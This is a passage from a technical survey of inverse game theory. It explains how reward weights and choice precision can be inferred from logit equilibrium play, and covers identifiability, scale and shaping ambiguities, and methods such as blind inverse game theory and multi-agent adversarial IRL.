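Liao and colleagues prove that the solution is unique exactly when the matrix of feature differences has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. Having at least d equations is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The same reasoning applies to games that are not zero-sum, such as the stag hunt. In this example, the observer knows that a shared stag is worth s to each hunter, a hare is worth h, and a failed stag hunt is worth nothing. At the equilibrium above, Row's play gives 0.929s − h = 0.859. Column's play gives the same equation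 because the hunters have the same rewards and behave in the same way, so the rank is one even though there are two equations and two unknowns. The true values s = 2 and h = 1 fit, but so do s = 3.08 and h = 2.

When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues estimate a set of possible weights θ instead of a single answer. The set contains every θ that satisfies the equations to within a chosen tolerance and is no larger than a chosen bound. Without the bound, the set would extend to infinity in the directions that the data don't constrain. An observer who needs a single answer can take the smallest θ that fits, but the data provide no evidence that it is the true one.

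The estimation has two steps: count how often each agent takes each action, then fit θ by least squares. When the rank condition holds, Liao and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the squared errors in the reward table is at most a constant times

(m² + n² + (m + n) ln(1/δ)) / N,

where N is the number of plays. The error itself therefore shrinks like 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as much data. The set estimate approaches the true set at the same rate.

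They tested the method on simulated agents at a precision of 0.5, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 plays and 100 repetitions for each sample size. In a 4 × 6 game with two unknown weights, the estimated rewards converged to the true ones at close to the predicted rate. A 6 × 6 game had six unknown weights and ten equations, but the rank condition failed, so at least five of the equations must have been redundant. In that game, the estimated rewards did not converge to the true ones, however much data the method had. Checking predictions for the same game would not have revealed the error, because the behaviour predicted from the estimated rewards still converged to the true behaviour.

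A third simulation used a game with six time steps and gave these average errors:

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the method converges with more data. The results for predicted play support this, since going from 50,000 to 100,000 samples cut the error by 27 per cent, close to the 29 per cent that a 1/√N rate implies. The error in rewards fell by only 8 per cent, which looks more like levelling off. In all three simulations, the agents followed the logit formula exactly and the method used their true precision, so the simulations tested the method's statistics but not whether real agents behave this way.

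### Why rare actions cause trouble

The inversion takes the logarithm of a frequency, and logarithms change fast near zero. One more appearance raises an action's estimated log-odds by about 0.01 if the action has already appeared 100 times, but by 0.69 if it has appeared only once. An action with probability 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 plays, in which case its estimated log-odds are minus infinity. Because the agent plays its worst actions least often, the observer's estimates are least precise for the outcomes the agent most wants to avoid.

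The 1/√N rate does not show this problem because it affects the constant. In Liao and colleagues' calculation of the tolerance their set estimate needs, one term grows with the inverse square of the rarest action's probability. Their least-squares fit also weights every action's equation equally, although the equations for rare actions are by far the noisiest. The simulations probably did not test this severely, because at a precision of 0.5 no action is very rare unless the differences in reward are large.

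Rare actions by the other agent create a separate problem by magnifying estimation errors. In the stag hunt equation, Column hunts hare only 7 per cent of the time, so y has a coefficient of 0.071. Even if the observer knew x exactly, an error of 0.05 on the right-hand side would become an error of 0.7 in y. Freihaut and Ramponi prove a general bound in which errors in the estimated behaviour are divided by the probability of the other agent's action and again by the estimate of that probability. In their setting, their guarantee of a given accuracy requires a number of samples that grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability. Halving that probability therefore multiplies the required number by 16, though fewer samples may be enough in practice.

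### When there are several equilibria

The stag hunt has three logit equilibria at λ = 3, but an observer can infer rewards without knowing which one the agents will choose, provided that all the data come from the same one. The observer puts Column's observed frequencies into Row's equation and solves for rewards that would make Row respond to them as Row did. Any other equilibria those rewards support do not affect the inference. A method that instead guesses the rewards, solves the game and compares the solution with the data has to specify which equilibrium to compare.

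Fu and colleagues use the same idea for Nash play. For each agent, they hold the others at their observed behaviour and solve a single-agent problem, without computing an equilibrium. They tested this on Keep-Away, a game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. They measured regret, here the most that either player could have gained by changing strategy alone. Agents trained on the inferred rewards had a regret of 0.067, compared with 0.033 for a method that needs an equilibrium solver and 41.3 for random play. Skipping the equilibrium computation therefore made the method only slightly worse at reproducing behaviour, though low regret does not show that the inferred rewards were the true ones.

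Pooling data from different equilibria makes the inversion give the wrong rewards. Suppose three quarters of the pairs of hunters settle where each hunts stag with probability 0.929, and the rest settle where the probability is 0.071. Hunters in the pooled data hunt stag 71 per cent of the time. Dividing the log-odds of that frequency by 3 gives an estimated advantage of 0.31 for stag over hare, but the true advantage against a partner who hunts stag 71 per cent of the time is 0.43. An observer who knew that a hare is worth 1 would conclude that a shared stag is worth 1.83 rather than 2, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error. The error arises because the logit formula holds within each group, but taking the log-odds of the average frequency gives a different result from averaging the groups' log-odds.

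An observer who knows which hunters played together can detect the mixture. In a single equilibrium the two hunters randomise independently, so if each hunted stag with probability 0.71, they would choose the same animal about 59 per cent of the time. In the mixed record they do so 87 per cent of the time. The problem does not arise in the zero-sum games that Liao and colleagues study, because those games have only one logit equilibrium for given rewards and precision.

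If the observer can separate the two groups, having both helps, because the hunters in each group are responding to very different partners. The group that mostly hunts stag gives 0.929s − h = 0.859, which cannot determine both s and h on its own. The group that mostly hunts hare gives 0.071s − h = −0.859. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s = 2, and then h = 1, which are the true rewards. This works only if both groups have the same rewards and precision.

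## Can rewards and the amount of error be estimated together?

The previous section assumed that the observer knows the agents' precision. An observer of real people has only a record of their actions, and must infer from it both what they want and how precisely they pursue it.

### Why choices leave the scale open

Multiply all of an agent's rewards by some positive number k and divide its precision by k. Every exponent in the logit formula stays the same, because

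(λ/k) × (k r(a)) = λ r(a),

so every choice probability stays the same too. Nobody else in the game sees any change in this agent's behaviour, so the equilibrium also survives. This is the scale ambiguity. Virk and colleagues describe it in terms of stakes: a careful agent with little to gain behaves exactly like a careless agent with a lot to gain. More data would not separate the two, and neither would data on how they play against new partners, since they would respond to any partner in the same way.

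Much of what an observer wants to know does not depend on the scale, including which outcomes the agent prefers and whether one difference in reward is twice as large as another. The scale matters when something of a fixed size enters the game. Suppose someone offers Row a payment worth 1 for each play of Down in the lopsided matching pennies game, and Column goes on playing as before. If Row's rewards are 9 and 1 and λ = 1, Row's rate of Up falls from 0.894 to 0.756. Rewards of 90 and 10 with λ = 0.1, or of 0.9 and 0.1 with λ = 10, fit the original play equally well, but the rate falls only to 0.884 in the first case and almost to zero in the second. An experimenter can therefore fix the scale by adding known payments and measuring how play changes.

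In a game, each agent's rewards have their own scale. Multiplying Row's rewards by ten and leaving Column's alone changes neither agent's behaviour if Row's precision falls to a tenth of its value. A mediator looking for the outcome with the highest total reward would need to know whether a win matters more to Row than to Column, but cannot infer this from their choices alone. Assuming that both agents have the same precision gives the mediator an answer, but it amounts to assuming that whoever chooses more consistently cares more.

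### When one reward is known

Suppose the observer knows that Row gets 1 from the match on Down and Right, and wants to find R, Row's reward from the match on Up and Left. Knowing one reward fixes Row's scale, but Row's play still gives only one equation for two unknowns:

λ(0.313R − 0.687) = 2.13.

Each row of the table below solves it.

| Row's λ | R | Up against the present Column | Up if Column always played Right |
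|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 0.894 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.894 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 0.894 | 0.119 |

The smaller reward is 1 in all of these solutions, so they are not rescaled copies of one another. They predict the same play by Row against the present Column but different play against other partners. If a partner always played Right, R would be irrelevant and the observer could infer λ directly from Row's mistakes. Without such a partner, the observer has to get λ from another source.

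An observer who knows that Column gets 1 from each mismatch can work out Column's precision from Column's play. Left's advantage for Column is 1 − 2 × 0.894 = −0.79, and Column's log-odds of Left over Right are also −0.79, so Column's precision is 1. If Row has the same precision, R must be 9. But if Row is 20 per cent more precise than Column, R is 7.9, and if Row is twice as precise, R is 5.6. The record fits all three combinations of R and Row's precision equally well.

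### Blind inverse game theory

Virk and colleagues propose a method for zero-sum games that they call blind inverse game theory, because the observer does not know the agents' temperature τ = 1/λ. It builds on the linear equations of Liao and colleagues, who assume that τ is known. Stacked together, the equations for both players are

Xθ = τy.

Here X is the matrix of differences in average features, θ is the vector of weights, and y is the vector of log-odds. Virk and colleagues classify this as a bilinear inverse problem, like removing an unknown blur from a photograph. Such problems are usually hard, but this one is not, because the observer gets X and y by counting actions, and dividing both sides by τ leaves an ordinary linear system for θ/τ.

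To separate θ from τ, the paper assumes that the observer knows C, the norm of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). It proves that exactly one pair of θ and τ fits the play if and only if X has rank d, where d is the number of weights, and the agents do not choose completely at random. The rank condition makes θ/τ unique, and dividing C by the norm of θ/τ then gives τ. The second condition is redundant. If X has rank d and the weights are not all zero, Xθ cannot be zero, so the log-odds cannot all be zero, as they would be if the agents chose completely at random.

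The estimator starts with the same counting and least-squares steps as Liao and colleagues' estimator, but the solution, v = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, estimates θ/τ. Dividing C by the norm of v gives an estimate of τ, and multiplying v by that estimate gives an estimate of θ.

Virk and colleagues prove that if every action has at least some minimum probability and the number of plays N is large enough, the estimation errors in θ and τ are both at most a constant times √((m + n) ln(1/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ, where m and n are the numbers of actions. In simulations, the error in θ shrank as N^(−0.49) and the error in τ as N^(−0.48), close to the theoretical rate of N^(−0.5).

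When the rank is too low, the observer can construct a confidence set instead. It contains every pair of θ and τ for which θ has norm C and the squared length of Xθ − τy is below a threshold. Because τ multiplies the sampling errors in y, the threshold depends on an upper limit for τ, which the observer has to know in advance. With high probability, the set includes every pair that fits the agents' true behaviour.

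Such a set can be very wide. If X has too low a rank, some changes to θ have no effect on behaviour. The observer can then pick a lower temperature, shrink the part of θ that affects behaviour, and restore its norm by changing the part that doesn't. Every temperature between zero and some maximum fits. In the stag hunt, for example, both hunters' play gave the single equation 0.929s − h = 0.859 at λ = 3. The true values s = 2 and h = 1 have a norm of about 2.24. An observer who knew this norm but not λ could conclude only that λ is at least 0.84.

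### What knowing the norm is worth

Virk and colleagues compared their method with that of Liao and colleagues in random zero-sum games with ten actions per player and five weights. They ran 50 trials of 10,000 plays each, with a true temperature of 2 and a true norm of 1. The last column below gives the error a method would have if it recovered the relative weights perfectly and got only the scale wrong.

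| How the method sets τ | Average error in θ | Error from scale alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates it from the known norm | 0.124 | 0 |
| Assumes 2, the true value | 0.140 | 0 |
| Assumes 1 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| Assumes 4 | 1.045 | 1 |

Assuming a temperature of 1 halves every weight, and assuming 4 doubles it. For weights with a norm of 1, this produces errors of 0.5 and 1, which make up nearly all of the error in the last two rows. Sampling error accounts for the rest. All four versions use the same least-squares step, so they would give the same relative weights from the same data, and rescaling any of the last three estimates to norm 1 would give the first.

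Virk and colleagues correctly say that their method, "without any prior knowledge" of τ, is nearly as accurate as one that is given τ, but their method is given the norm of θ instead. Once the observer has θ/τ, the norm of θ determines τ, and vice versa, so the experiment compares an observer who has the correct norm with observers who have wrong temperatures. An observer who assumed a norm of 2 would make an error of about 1, the same as one who assumed a temperature of 4.

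The blind method's error is slightly smaller, 0.124 against 0.140, probably also because of the norm. An observer who knows τ must still estimate all five dimensions of θ, whereas knowing the norm rules out errors in the length of θ. If the errors are spread evenly over the five dimensions, this should reduce the total error by about a tenth, which is close to the observed 11 per cent.

Virk and colleagues also tested the method with incorrect norms, ranging from a tenth of the true value to ten times the true value, in games with 20 actions per player and eight weights. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the norm, but the relative weights remained accurate. They argue that relative weights are often enough for modelling behaviour, and this is the best argument for the method.

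An observer of real agents probably could not know the norm of their reward weights, because it depends on the units of the features. A driver's weights, for example, have a different norm if distances are in kilometres instead of metres. The observer can set the norm to 1 by convention and lose nothing if only relative weights matter. But the estimated temperature then measures how noisy the agent is relative to how much it cares. If two drivers have estimated temperatures of 1 and 2, the second may be twice as noisy or may care half as much about everything.

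### Do agents share a precision?

Both methods assume that the two players have the same temperature. In a zero-sum game, both players' choices depend on the same reward table, so an observer could test this assumption by giving each player a separate temperature and solving for both along with the weights. In the simulated games with ten actions per player, this would give 18 equations for seven unknowns. Unless most of the equations were redundant, they would determine the ratio of the two temperatures and everything else except the common scale. But in games like Row and Column's, each player's equations contain only that player's own rewards and precision, so a difference in precision can be mistaken for a difference in rewards.

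Experiments with known payments give some evidence on whether people share the same precision, λ. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, had people play asymmetric games with two actions per player, in which the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. According to Haile and colleagues, logit equilibrium did not fit the data when both players had to have the same λ, so McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed separate values. Observers did not have to infer rewards in these games. If the rewards had been unknown, the same difference in precision would have distorted the inferred rewards without any visible misfit.

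Differences between players cause another problem. As *Homogeneity Bias* points out, experimenters usually estimate one logit parameter for a whole pool of subjects, although people can be expected to differ in how often they make errors. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) cites Russell Golman's result that the combined choices of logit agents with different precisions do not follow the logit formula. The table below shows why. Half the agents have λ = 0.5, half have λ = 2, and the observer sees only their combined choices between two actions.

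| Difference in expected reward | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better action chosen | 57.7% | 75.2% | 85.7% | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| Precision the observer would infer | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

When the difference in reward is small, both halves of the group make many mistakes, and the inferred precision is close to their average of 1.25. When the difference is large, the precise agents almost never choose the worse action, so nearly all the mistakes come from the careless ones. The inferred precision then drops by half, even though no agent's precision has changed. An observer who knew only that λ was 1.25 on average would therefore underestimate large differences, estimating a true difference of 8 as 3.8.

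Hoelzemann and colleagues found signs of such differences between people in a matching pennies experiment. They allowed each participant to have a different utility for money and a different distribution of errors, without assuming a formula for either. They could then reject quantal response for only 30 per cent of participants. Stronger assumptions, including that everyone was alike, led to substantially more rejections. Differences between people may account for only part of the improvement, because the researchers also relaxed the logit form and the assumption that people are indifferent to risk.

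### Does precision change with the stakes?

An observer might hope to measure people's precision in a game with known payments and use it to infer their rewards in another. This requires assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same when the rewards change, which Haile and colleagues call invariance. The assumption may not hold. People may concentrate harder when more is at stake, which would raise their precision. Their errors may instead grow with the sums involved, as when someone estimates every amount to within 10 per cent, which would lower it. Haile and colleagues note that if errors grow with the stakes, QRE could lose one of its attractions, the prediction that people make mistakes less often when they stand to lose more by them.

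McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber changed the size of the payments without changing the Nash equilibrium, and found that logit equilibrium failed to predict the effect of higher stakes. This counts against a fixed λ. A similar test in the Row and Column game would be to double every reward, which should lower Column's rate of Left from 31 to 19 per cent.

Differences between players may partly explain this. In the pooled example above, doubling the difference in reward from 1 to 2 raises the group's log-odds by only 61 per cent, whereas it would double a single logit agent's. A mixed group therefore responds less to higher stakes than the standard model predicts, even if each member's precision is constant.

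Haile and colleagues reviewed other evidence on whether one distribution of errors holds across experiments. Researchers usually avoid the question by estimating λ separately for each treatment. One exception is a 1999 study of the traveller's dilemma, in which two players do best by slightly undercutting each other's claims. It found that a single distribution could explain how behaviour changed with the payoffs. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed distribution in a formal test in 2002, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found in 2004 that it predicted poorly across different games, suggesting that the errors vary with the scale of the payoffs. Several studies also found that the best-fitting distribution changes as players gain experience, so even one player's precision may change over a long record.

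### Does precision depend on the game?

Much larger experiments now allow researchers to estimate how precision varies from game to game. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 different games against new partners and received no feedback between games. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, and each person earned one cent per point from one randomly chosen game.

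Zhu and colleagues scored models by how well they predicted choices in games not used to fit them. Random prediction scored 0, and a neural network that predicted choices directly from the payoffs scored 100. In the supplement to the preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), logit equilibrium scored 76.5 with the same precision in every game and 80 when a neural network set the precision for each game. Adding risk aversion raised these scores to 78 and 86.

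The improvement was similar for a model in which players reason only two steps ahead. It scored 86 with fixed settings and 96 when players' own precision and the precision they attributed to others could vary with the game. Varying players' own precision mattered more than varying the precision they attributed to others. The results also held in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, where letting precision vary reduced the mean squared error of the most flexible version of logit equilibrium from 0.0166 to roughly 0.011.

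Zhu and colleagues examined how the precision fitted to each game varied with features of its payoffs, to find out what makes people less precise. Average precision in the two-step model was 9.28. The table shows the estimated change in precision for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature of the game | Change in precision |
|---|---|
| Own largest payoff exceeds the other player's by more | −0.85 |
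| Some equilibrium gives both players their largest payoff | +0.80 |
| Own payoffs vary more | −0.40 |
| Equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning to find | −0.38 |
| Own largest payoff is bigger | −0.30 |
| Own actions are harder to compare | −0.28 |

Zhu and colleagues combine these features into an index of complexity. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index and, in the second experiment, were less sure that they had chosen well. The correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.24), but they are useful evidence because response times and stated confidence do not depend on any model of choice. The correlations suggest that at least part of the variation in precision reflects how difficult the games are.

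Some of the variation may have other causes. The models assume that people care only about their own payoffs, so a player who gave up money to narrow the gap between their payoff and the other player's would look imprecise. This could be why the difference between the players' largest payoffs has the biggest effect in the table. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the models to the combined choices of everyone who played each game. As the pooled example showed, combining people with different precisions makes precision appear to fall when differences in reward are large. This could partly explain the negative effects of larger and more variable payoffs.

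Those two effects agree with the results of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. Doubling every payoff in a game raises both the largest payoff and the variation in payoffs, which suggests lower precision. Zhu and colleagues had expected larger maximum payoffs to make games easier.

### Inferring the scale when precision varies

If researchers could learn how precision depends on the game, an observer might use that relationship to infer rewards in other games. But every feature in Zhu and colleagues' index is calculated from the payoffs, which the observer doesn't know. The observer would have to find rewards that, together with the precision they imply, reproduce the agents' behaviour.

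How well this could work depends on how quickly precision falls as the stakes rise. Suppose that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by S multiplies its precision by S^(−b), with b between 0 and 1. Behaviour depends on the product of precision and rewards, which is then multiplied by S^(1−b). If an observer infers S from behaviour but is wrong about the agent's original precision by a factor of k, the estimate of S will be wrong by a factor of k^(1/(1−b)).

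If b = 0, precision does not depend on the stakes, and assuming a precision 10 per cent too low makes the inferred rewards 11 per cent too high. The same mistake makes them 23 per cent too high at b = 0.5 and 69 per cent too high at b = 0.8. At b = 1, agents behave the same whatever the stakes, so even an observer who knows exactly how precision depends on the game cannot infer the scale of their rewards from their choices.

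## What changes when the game unfolds over time?

In a Markov game, an agent has to weigh an action's later consequences as well as its immediate reward. A driver who closes up on the car ahead gains a few metres but loses room to brake. The value of that room depends on how well everyone, including the driver, will drive in the next few seconds.

Suppose Row can stay at home, which is worth 1.5, or walk to the forest and play the stag hunt with Column. If neither hunter made mistakes, they could both hunt stag and the trip would be worth 2. At a precision of 3, in the equilibrium where each hunts stag with probability 0.929, Row's expected reward is 1.80. At a precision of 2, the only equilibrium has both choosing at random, and the trip is worth 1, less than staying at home. Row's decision at home therefore depends on the mistakes both hunters are likely to make in the forest.

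### Logit choice in a Markov game

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Let π₁(a|s) and π₂(b|s) be Row's and Column's policies, p(s′|s, a, b) the probability of the next state, and γ the discount factor, by which agents multiply rewards for each step of delay. Row's logit play satisfies three equations:

Q₁(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) [r₁(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a, b) V₁(s′)]

π₁(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/τ₁) / Σ_a′ exp(Q₁(s, a′)/τ₁)

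V₁(s) = τ₁ ln Σ_a exp(Q₁(s, a)/τ₁)

Column's equations have the same form:

Q₂(s, b) = Σ_a π₁(a|s) [r₂(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a, b) V₂(s′)]

π₂(b|s) = exp(Q₂(s, b)/τ₂) / Σ_b′ exp(Q₂(s, b′)/τ₂)

V₂(s) = τ₂ ln Σ_b exp(Q₂(s, b)/τ₂)

Q is the value of an action, including its immediate reward and what follows, and V is the value of being in a state. The equations are entropy-regularised, or "soft", Bellman equations. V₁(s) equals the average of Q₁ under Row's policy plus τ₁ times the entropy of that policy. A pair of policies that satisfies all six equations is a logit equilibrium of the Markov game.

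For a single agent, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution. In a game, Row's values are unique only once Column's policy is fixed, and there can be several equilibria. With the same rewards and precision, Row walks to the forest 76 per cent of the time if the hunters will go on to play the equilibrium where both usually hunt stag, but 19 per cent of the time if they will play the one where both usually hunt hare.

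The entropy term raises the question of error or objective again. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define logit QRE for Markov games without the term, so an agent's future deviations from its best action simply cost it reward. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, include it, and note that an earlier concept called Markov quantal response equilibrium is inconsistent with the soft equations. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists read the entropy term as the expected value of rewards that the agent sees and the analyst does not. They also describe a Bayesian method from 2007 in which the agent plans as if it will always choose the best action in future, though its choices are in fact noisy. Row's value for the same stag hunt differs across these versions:

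| How Row regards its own future choices | Value of the hunt |
|---|---|
| Expects always to choose the best action | 1.86 |
| Expects to make mistakes, which cost reward | 1.80 |
| Counts the variation as part of the reward | 1.88 |

These readings all predict the same behaviour in a one-shot game, but they predict different behaviour over time. If the entropy term is part of the agent's objective, a state that offers ten equally good actions is worth τ ln 10 more than a state that offers one of them, so agents should seek out states with many options. If the noise is only error, the extra options add no value. An observer who knew the rewards could use this difference to test the readings, but one who has to infer the rewards could explain the same behaviour by assuming that the agent gets more reward in states with many options.

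### The shaping ambiguity

Choose any function h that gives a number for each state, and change Row's reward to

r₁′(s, a, b) = r₁(s, a, b) + h(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a, b) h(s′).

Suppose Row's new values are V₁(s) + h(s). Putting them into the equation for Q₁ adds γ times the expected h(s′), which cancels the last term above and leaves Q₁(s, a) + h(s). Every action in state s gains the same amount, h(s), so Row's choice probabilities stay the same. The equation for V₁ then gives V₁(s) + h(s), as supposed. Column faces the same behaviour from Row, so the original choice probabilities are still an equilibrium. This change to Row's reward is called potential-based shaping.

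In the example, suppose h is 1 in the forest and 0 everywhere else, again without discounting. The shaped rewards then imply that Row dislikes the walk by 1 and gains 1 from being in the forest, whatever happens there. Row behaves exactly as before. But suppose the road is now blocked half the time, and Row turns back and gets nothing when it is. Row sets out 16 per cent of the time under the true rewards, whereas the shaped rewards predict 4 per cent.

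The scale ambiguity also carries over to Markov games, and shaping is a separate ambiguity. Scale is one unknown number per agent, while shaping adds one for every state. Known payments can reveal the scale, but they add the same amount to the true and the shaped rewards, so they can't reveal h. Blocking the road can reveal h, though the scale remains unknown.

### When a second environment helps

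For a single agent with a known temperature, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that shaping is the only ambiguity. Every reward that produces a given policy π has the form

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′),

and every choice of v gives such a reward, with v as the agent's value function. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of v.

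If the observer sees agents with the same reward in two environments, each environment gives a formula for that reward. Setting the formulas equal produces nk equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough that only trivial changes to the values satisfy both sets of equations. The environments may differ in how actions change the state, or only in the discount factor. If only the discount factor differs, the agent's actions must still have enough influence on the next state. If they had none, the agent would behave the same way however much it cared about the future. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

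Sometimes one environment is enough. An agent with a deadline looks fewer steps ahead as the deadline approaches, so its early and late choices act as evidence from different environments. If the reward does not change over time, the observer knows the reward at the end, and the agent's actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths, the observer can again identify the reward up to a constant. One environment can also be enough if the reward depends only on the state. In deterministic environments, the reward can then be identified if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either from some common state by choosing a different action, or if a chain of such links connects them.

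Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one action, such as quitting, in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit behaviour perfectly while its rewards and some of its predictions are wrong.

Cao and colleagues' result for two environments also assumes that the temperature is known and the same in both. If the temperature is the same but unknown, the observer learns only the reward divided by the temperature. If people become less precise in a harder environment, as the experiments in the previous section suggest they may, the observer will mistake the change in precision for evidence about the reward.

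Inferring rewards is even harder in games. If we hold Column's policy fixed, Row faces a single-agent problem, and Cao and colleagues' theorem gives Row's rewards averaged over Column's actions, up to shaping. In a game with two actions each, Row has four rewards per state, but Row's policy reveals only one log-odds, so three numbers per state remain unknown. Shaping accounts for only one of them. A new environment will usually change Column's behaviour as well, and therefore Row's average reward, so the theorem about two environments no longer applies directly unless Row's reward depends only on the state and Row's own action. A later section discusses how many environments and rival policies an observer needs in general.

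### Multi-agent adversarial IRL

Solving a Markov game again for every guess at the rewards is slow, and infeasible in large games. Yu and colleagues designed multi-agent adversarial IRL (MA-AIRL) for games with many or continuous states, where the observer can run the game but has no formula for how actions change the state.

The method uses its own equilibrium concept, logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). In a one-shot game, the LSBRE is the stable distribution that joint actions would reach if the agents took turns revising their actions over many rounds. At each turn, an agent sees the others' current actions and redraws its own, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × its reward given those actions). Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique, draws from a joint distribution in the same way, by redrawing one variable at a time given the others. In a Markov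 game with a fixed number of steps, the construction starts at the last step and works backwards, adding the value of later steps to each reward.

Agents in a QRE respond to how likely the others are to take each action, whereas agents in an LSBRE respond to what the others are actually doing. In the stag hunt at λ = 3, the hunters in the unique LSBRE choose the same animal 95 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases it is the stag. The same game has three QREs, and the hunters choose independently in all of them.

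An observer who assumes LSBRE when agents choose independently will infer the wrong rewards. Suppose the hunters are in the QRE where each hunts stag with probability 0.929. Row then hunts stag equally often whether Column is hunting stag or hare, so the observer would conclude that stag is better than hare for Row by 0.86 whatever Column does. In fact, stag is better by 1 if Column hunts stag and worse by 1 if Column hunts hare.

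### Pseudolikelihood

Under LSBRE there is no simple formula for the probability of a joint action, so Yu and colleagues use the pseudolikelihood instead. This is the product of each agent's probability of acting as it did given what the others did, and each of these probabilities has a logit formula. They state that, with enough data, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same answer as maximising the true likelihood.

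That is sound when the logit formulas are the conditional probabilities of the joint play, as they are when all agents share one reward function. In competitive games, the formulas can contradict one another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work showing that the mismatch is small when the formulas are learned from a large dataset. But here the formulas come from the agents' rewards, and the mismatch can be large.

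In Row and Column's lopsided matching pennies, the error is large enough to reverse Row's apparent preference. If they revise in turn at λ = 1, Row settles at playing Up 60 per cent of the time and Column at playing Left 45 per cent of the time. Row's formula gives Up a probability of 99.99 per cent when Column plays Left. But if Column was the last to revise, Column has usually just moved away from whatever Row was matching, so Row is playing Up in only 36 per cent of the cases where Column is playing Left. Maximising the pseudolikelihood on such data would suggest that Row prefers Down by 0.6 when Column plays Left, although Row actually prefers Up by 9.

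### Discriminators and policies

The pseudolikelihood still contains a sum over all possible courses of play, which MA-AIRL estimates by sampling. For each agent i it trains two neural networks: a policy qᵢ, which imitates the expert demonstrator, and a discriminator, which estimates how likely it is that an action came from the expert:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ).

Training repeats three steps:

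1. The current policies play the game and generate new data.
2. Each discriminator adjusts fᵢ to get better at telling the experts' actions from the policies' actions.
3. Each policy adjusts to increase the average of fᵢ − ln qᵢ, which favours actions that look expert and also favours variety.

Suppose the expert takes some action 80 per cent of the time, and the policy has learned to do the same. The discriminator can then do no better than guess, so Dᵢ is one half and fᵢ is ln 0.8. In general, fᵢ approaches the logarithm of the expert's choice probability. A reward of this form can fit any behaviour, but it is usually not the agent's own reward.

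MA-AIRL splits fᵢ into gᵢ + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s), where gᵢ is meant to learn the true reward and hᵢ to absorb the shaping. Rawat and Rust give the conditions under which this provably works for the single-agent method that MA-AIRL extends: actions have deterministic effects, the true reward depends only on the state, and g takes only the state as input. In MA-AIRL, gᵢ also takes the agent's action as input. To the extent that the state and action predict the next state, gᵢ can offset any change in hᵢ, so the correct split cannot be identified from the data. Yu and colleagues claim only to mitigate the shaping problem.

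### What the experiments measured

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks. In navigation, three agents cooperate to reach three landmarks. In communication, a speaker guides a listener to one landmark. The third task is a version of Keep-Away in which the adversary must infer the target from the other agent's behaviour. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, then gave MA-AIRL 200 expert episodes of 50 steps each. They compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, which is designed to imitate behaviour without recovering rewards.

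MA-AIRL imitated the experts well. In navigation its policies averaged −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391.3 for random play. In communication both MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL came within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7. The Keep-Away results are less clear, because several differences are smaller than the reported variation between training runs.

The table shows how closely the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones.

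| Task | Linear, MA-AIRL | Linear, MA-GAIL | Rank, MA-AIRL | Rank, MA-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.882 | 0.556 | 0.934 | 0.792 |
| Communication | 0.848 | 0.612 | 0.936 | 0.879 |
| Keep-Away | 0.694 | 0.445 | 0.721 | 0.538 |

MA-AIRL does better throughout, but in the competitive task its inferred rewards account for only about half of the variation in the true ones. Correlations also ignore scale, so a reward ten times too large would score just as well. Yu and colleagues did not retrain agents on the inferred rewards in a changed environment, where shaping would cause errors. Rawat and Rust report one such test of the single-agent method, in which a simulated four-legged ant trained on the inferred reward learned to crawl after two of its legs were disabled. An ant trained with the imitation method failed completely.

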